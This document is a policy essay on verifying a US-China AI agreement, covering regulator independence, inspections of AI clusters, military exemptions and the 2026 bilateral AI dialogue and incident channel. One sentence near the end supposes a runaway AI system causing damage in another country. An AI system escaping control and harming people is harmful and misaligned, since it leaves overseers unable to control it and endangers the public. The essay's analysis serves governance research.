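Many treaty proposals assume that each country will have an independent regulator to police its own companies. *Local detours on a narrow path*, a critique of one such proposal, says the proposed regulators could stop training runs, permanently revoke licences, prosecute individuals and even dissolve a company. But it also says that regulatory independence "isn't really an aspiration" in China's political system.

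If this is right, a treaty that relied on independent Chinese regulators would require the political change that the INF Treaty did not. It would be better to name a ministry that answers to the leadership and can let inspectors in when ordered to, as China's commerce ministry does for end-use checks. The other parties to the treaty could then judge the ministry by what foreign inspectors find. China has worked this way with chemical weapons inspectors for almost three decades.

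Such an arrangement has a weakness: it depends on subordinates obeying orders, and Soviet subordinates sometimes did not. Gorbachev ordered openness but received a misleading letter about biological weapons. A Chinese leader who had promised to declare large training runs might not learn of one in an army laboratory until it had finished, if at all. An independent regulator would help, but China does not have one. Inspectors would therefore need access to military clusters as well as commercial ones, and access to military clusters is much harder to get.

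China would also need a reason to agree, as the Soviet Union and Iran did. The obvious inducement is relief from American chip controls. In The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*, an economist called it "very important for China" to stop the spiral of new controls. But Chinese companies are ordering few of the chips they are already allowed to buy, and the offer will lose value as they learn to make their own. Selling China more chips would also speed up the work that was supposed to be monitored under the agreement.

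### Would Americans accept Chinese inspectors?

An agreement between equals would let Chinese inspectors into American data centres. In 1987 the American government withdrew its own demand for wide inspection when its intelligence agencies considered the prospect of Soviet officers coming to their sites, and it would have more reasons to hesitate now.

Secrets are harder to separate at an AI cluster than they were at a missile plant. Daley points out that one cluster may serve commercial customers, permitted research, intelligence analysis and military programmes. An inspector who wanted to know whether 100,000 chips could work as a single machine would look at how they were connected. A laboratory would want to hide that layout because it is part of its competitive advantage. Under New START, a cloth cover could hide the shape of warheads while still letting inspectors count them, but covering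 a cluster's cables would hide some of the evidence the inspector needed.

Poor relations between the United States and China add to the difficulty. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reported in May 2026 that the White House had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" efforts to steal American technology. Dodge and Hochberg cite the disclosure by Anthropic, an American AI company, that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model for most of the work in a spying campaign against about 30 targets. Company lawyers would remember the Pfizer visits, and this time the visitors would represent the country that is home to their companies' main competitors.

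Still, Soviet inspectors did monitor a private rocket factory in Utah for years, from outside the workshops. A similar arrangement might be acceptable for AI. Inspectors could count chips by serial number in a hall where the host had screened off the cabling, and recording devices could track how the chips are used, once such devices work. The inspectors might also come from third countries. AMC Insights argues that governments find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political, and Iran accepted IAEA inspectors while excluding Americans. But the United States and China would have few neutral experts to call on, because most people who understand the largest clusters work for American or Chinese companies.

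Military and intelligence clusters are likely to be the sticking point. American agencies would probably insist on exempting theirs, and China would then exempt its own. With those exemptions, an army laboratory could train the most worrying models, and the other government would get no warning from the agreement. Without them, both governments would have to admit inspectors to places that neither has ever shown the other. A possible compromise is to exempt small military clusters and count large ones, since a cluster too small to cross the threshold within a year or two poses less danger of surprise. This would copy the INF rule that inspectors could ignore any room too small for a missile stage.

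The current administration has shown no interest in going that far. Trump told the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. In an interview the same week, he said that he and Xi both wanted AI safety rules and would work together on reasonable ones (Reuters' *Trump says he and China's Xi want moderate AI rules*). Rules that each country applied to its own companies would be consistent with both statements and would not require Chinese inspectors.

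### The US-China dialogue of 2026

The two governments have begun to talk about AI, but not yet about verification. Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start an official dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the first session took place in September, as part of the eighth round of trade talks. Bessent led the American side, and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese side.

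Xi visited Washington later that month. On 26 September, China's state news agency announced that the two countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents (Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026)). The two governments described the result differently. The White House said that the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence" (CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026)). China's foreign ministry kept its own term and said that it "respects the US side's wording" (Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*). The American government also called November's meeting the first, while China counted it as the second.

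Chinese officials have welcomed the talks in general terms. Guo Jiakun, a foreign ministry spokesman, called them an "important pathway" and said that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI (Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). When a reporter asked in November about an AI supply-chain agreement between the United States and nine other countries, his colleague Mao Ning said that AI was the common wealth of all humanity and that countries should not form "closed and exclusive small circles" (China News Service, 2026). Neither spokesperson offered or requested inspections.

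Chinese scholars have been more specific. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University argues that each country makes both less secure by seeking safety through a technological lead. She says cooperation should start with reciprocity, including exchanges about safety incidents and methods of testing models (quoted in *China US launch AI dialogue*). Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told the news agency AFP that leaving American chip exports to other meetings might improve the atmosphere. He may be right, but chips are also the main thing the United States could offer, and the trade officials in charge of the dialogue are well placed to bargain over them. A commentary from his centre, CISS, expresses concern that the United States is shaping most of the agenda and that rivalry could overshadow the talks.

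*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports that on 10 November Bessent hoped the two countries would warn each other promptly of serious incidents and expected them to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. Bessent said that Trump and Xi agreed at Shenzhen nine days later that humans should always be involved in military decisions. No written statement from the meeting includes this promise, and neither government has explained how anyone would check it.

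A channel for reporting incidents is much easier to agree on than inspections, because each country decides what to report. It resembles the missile-launch notices that Russia and the United States kept exchanging after New START inspections ended. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first have to make their large AI companies report serious incidents to them, and then agree how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. Chernobyl suggests that a closed state may not report an accident promptly, since Moscow admitted it only after Sweden had detected the fallout. A runaway AI system might do damage in another country without leaving such a clear trail.

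The dialogue could also prepare for verification without committing either country to it. IFP wants the American government to use it to write joint guidelines on rapidly improving AI and to develop ways of checking them. In a Caixin commentary (2026), Gilad Abiri proposed instead that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Either subject would need technical staff from both countries, and a dialogue run by trade officials may not have them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that disputes about access and verification could easily disrupt the talks. McGuire thought September's modest results might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

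United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper, reported that the November round was due on the 27th. News coverage into early December did not confirm that the meeting took place or report a result. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami on 14 and 15 December.
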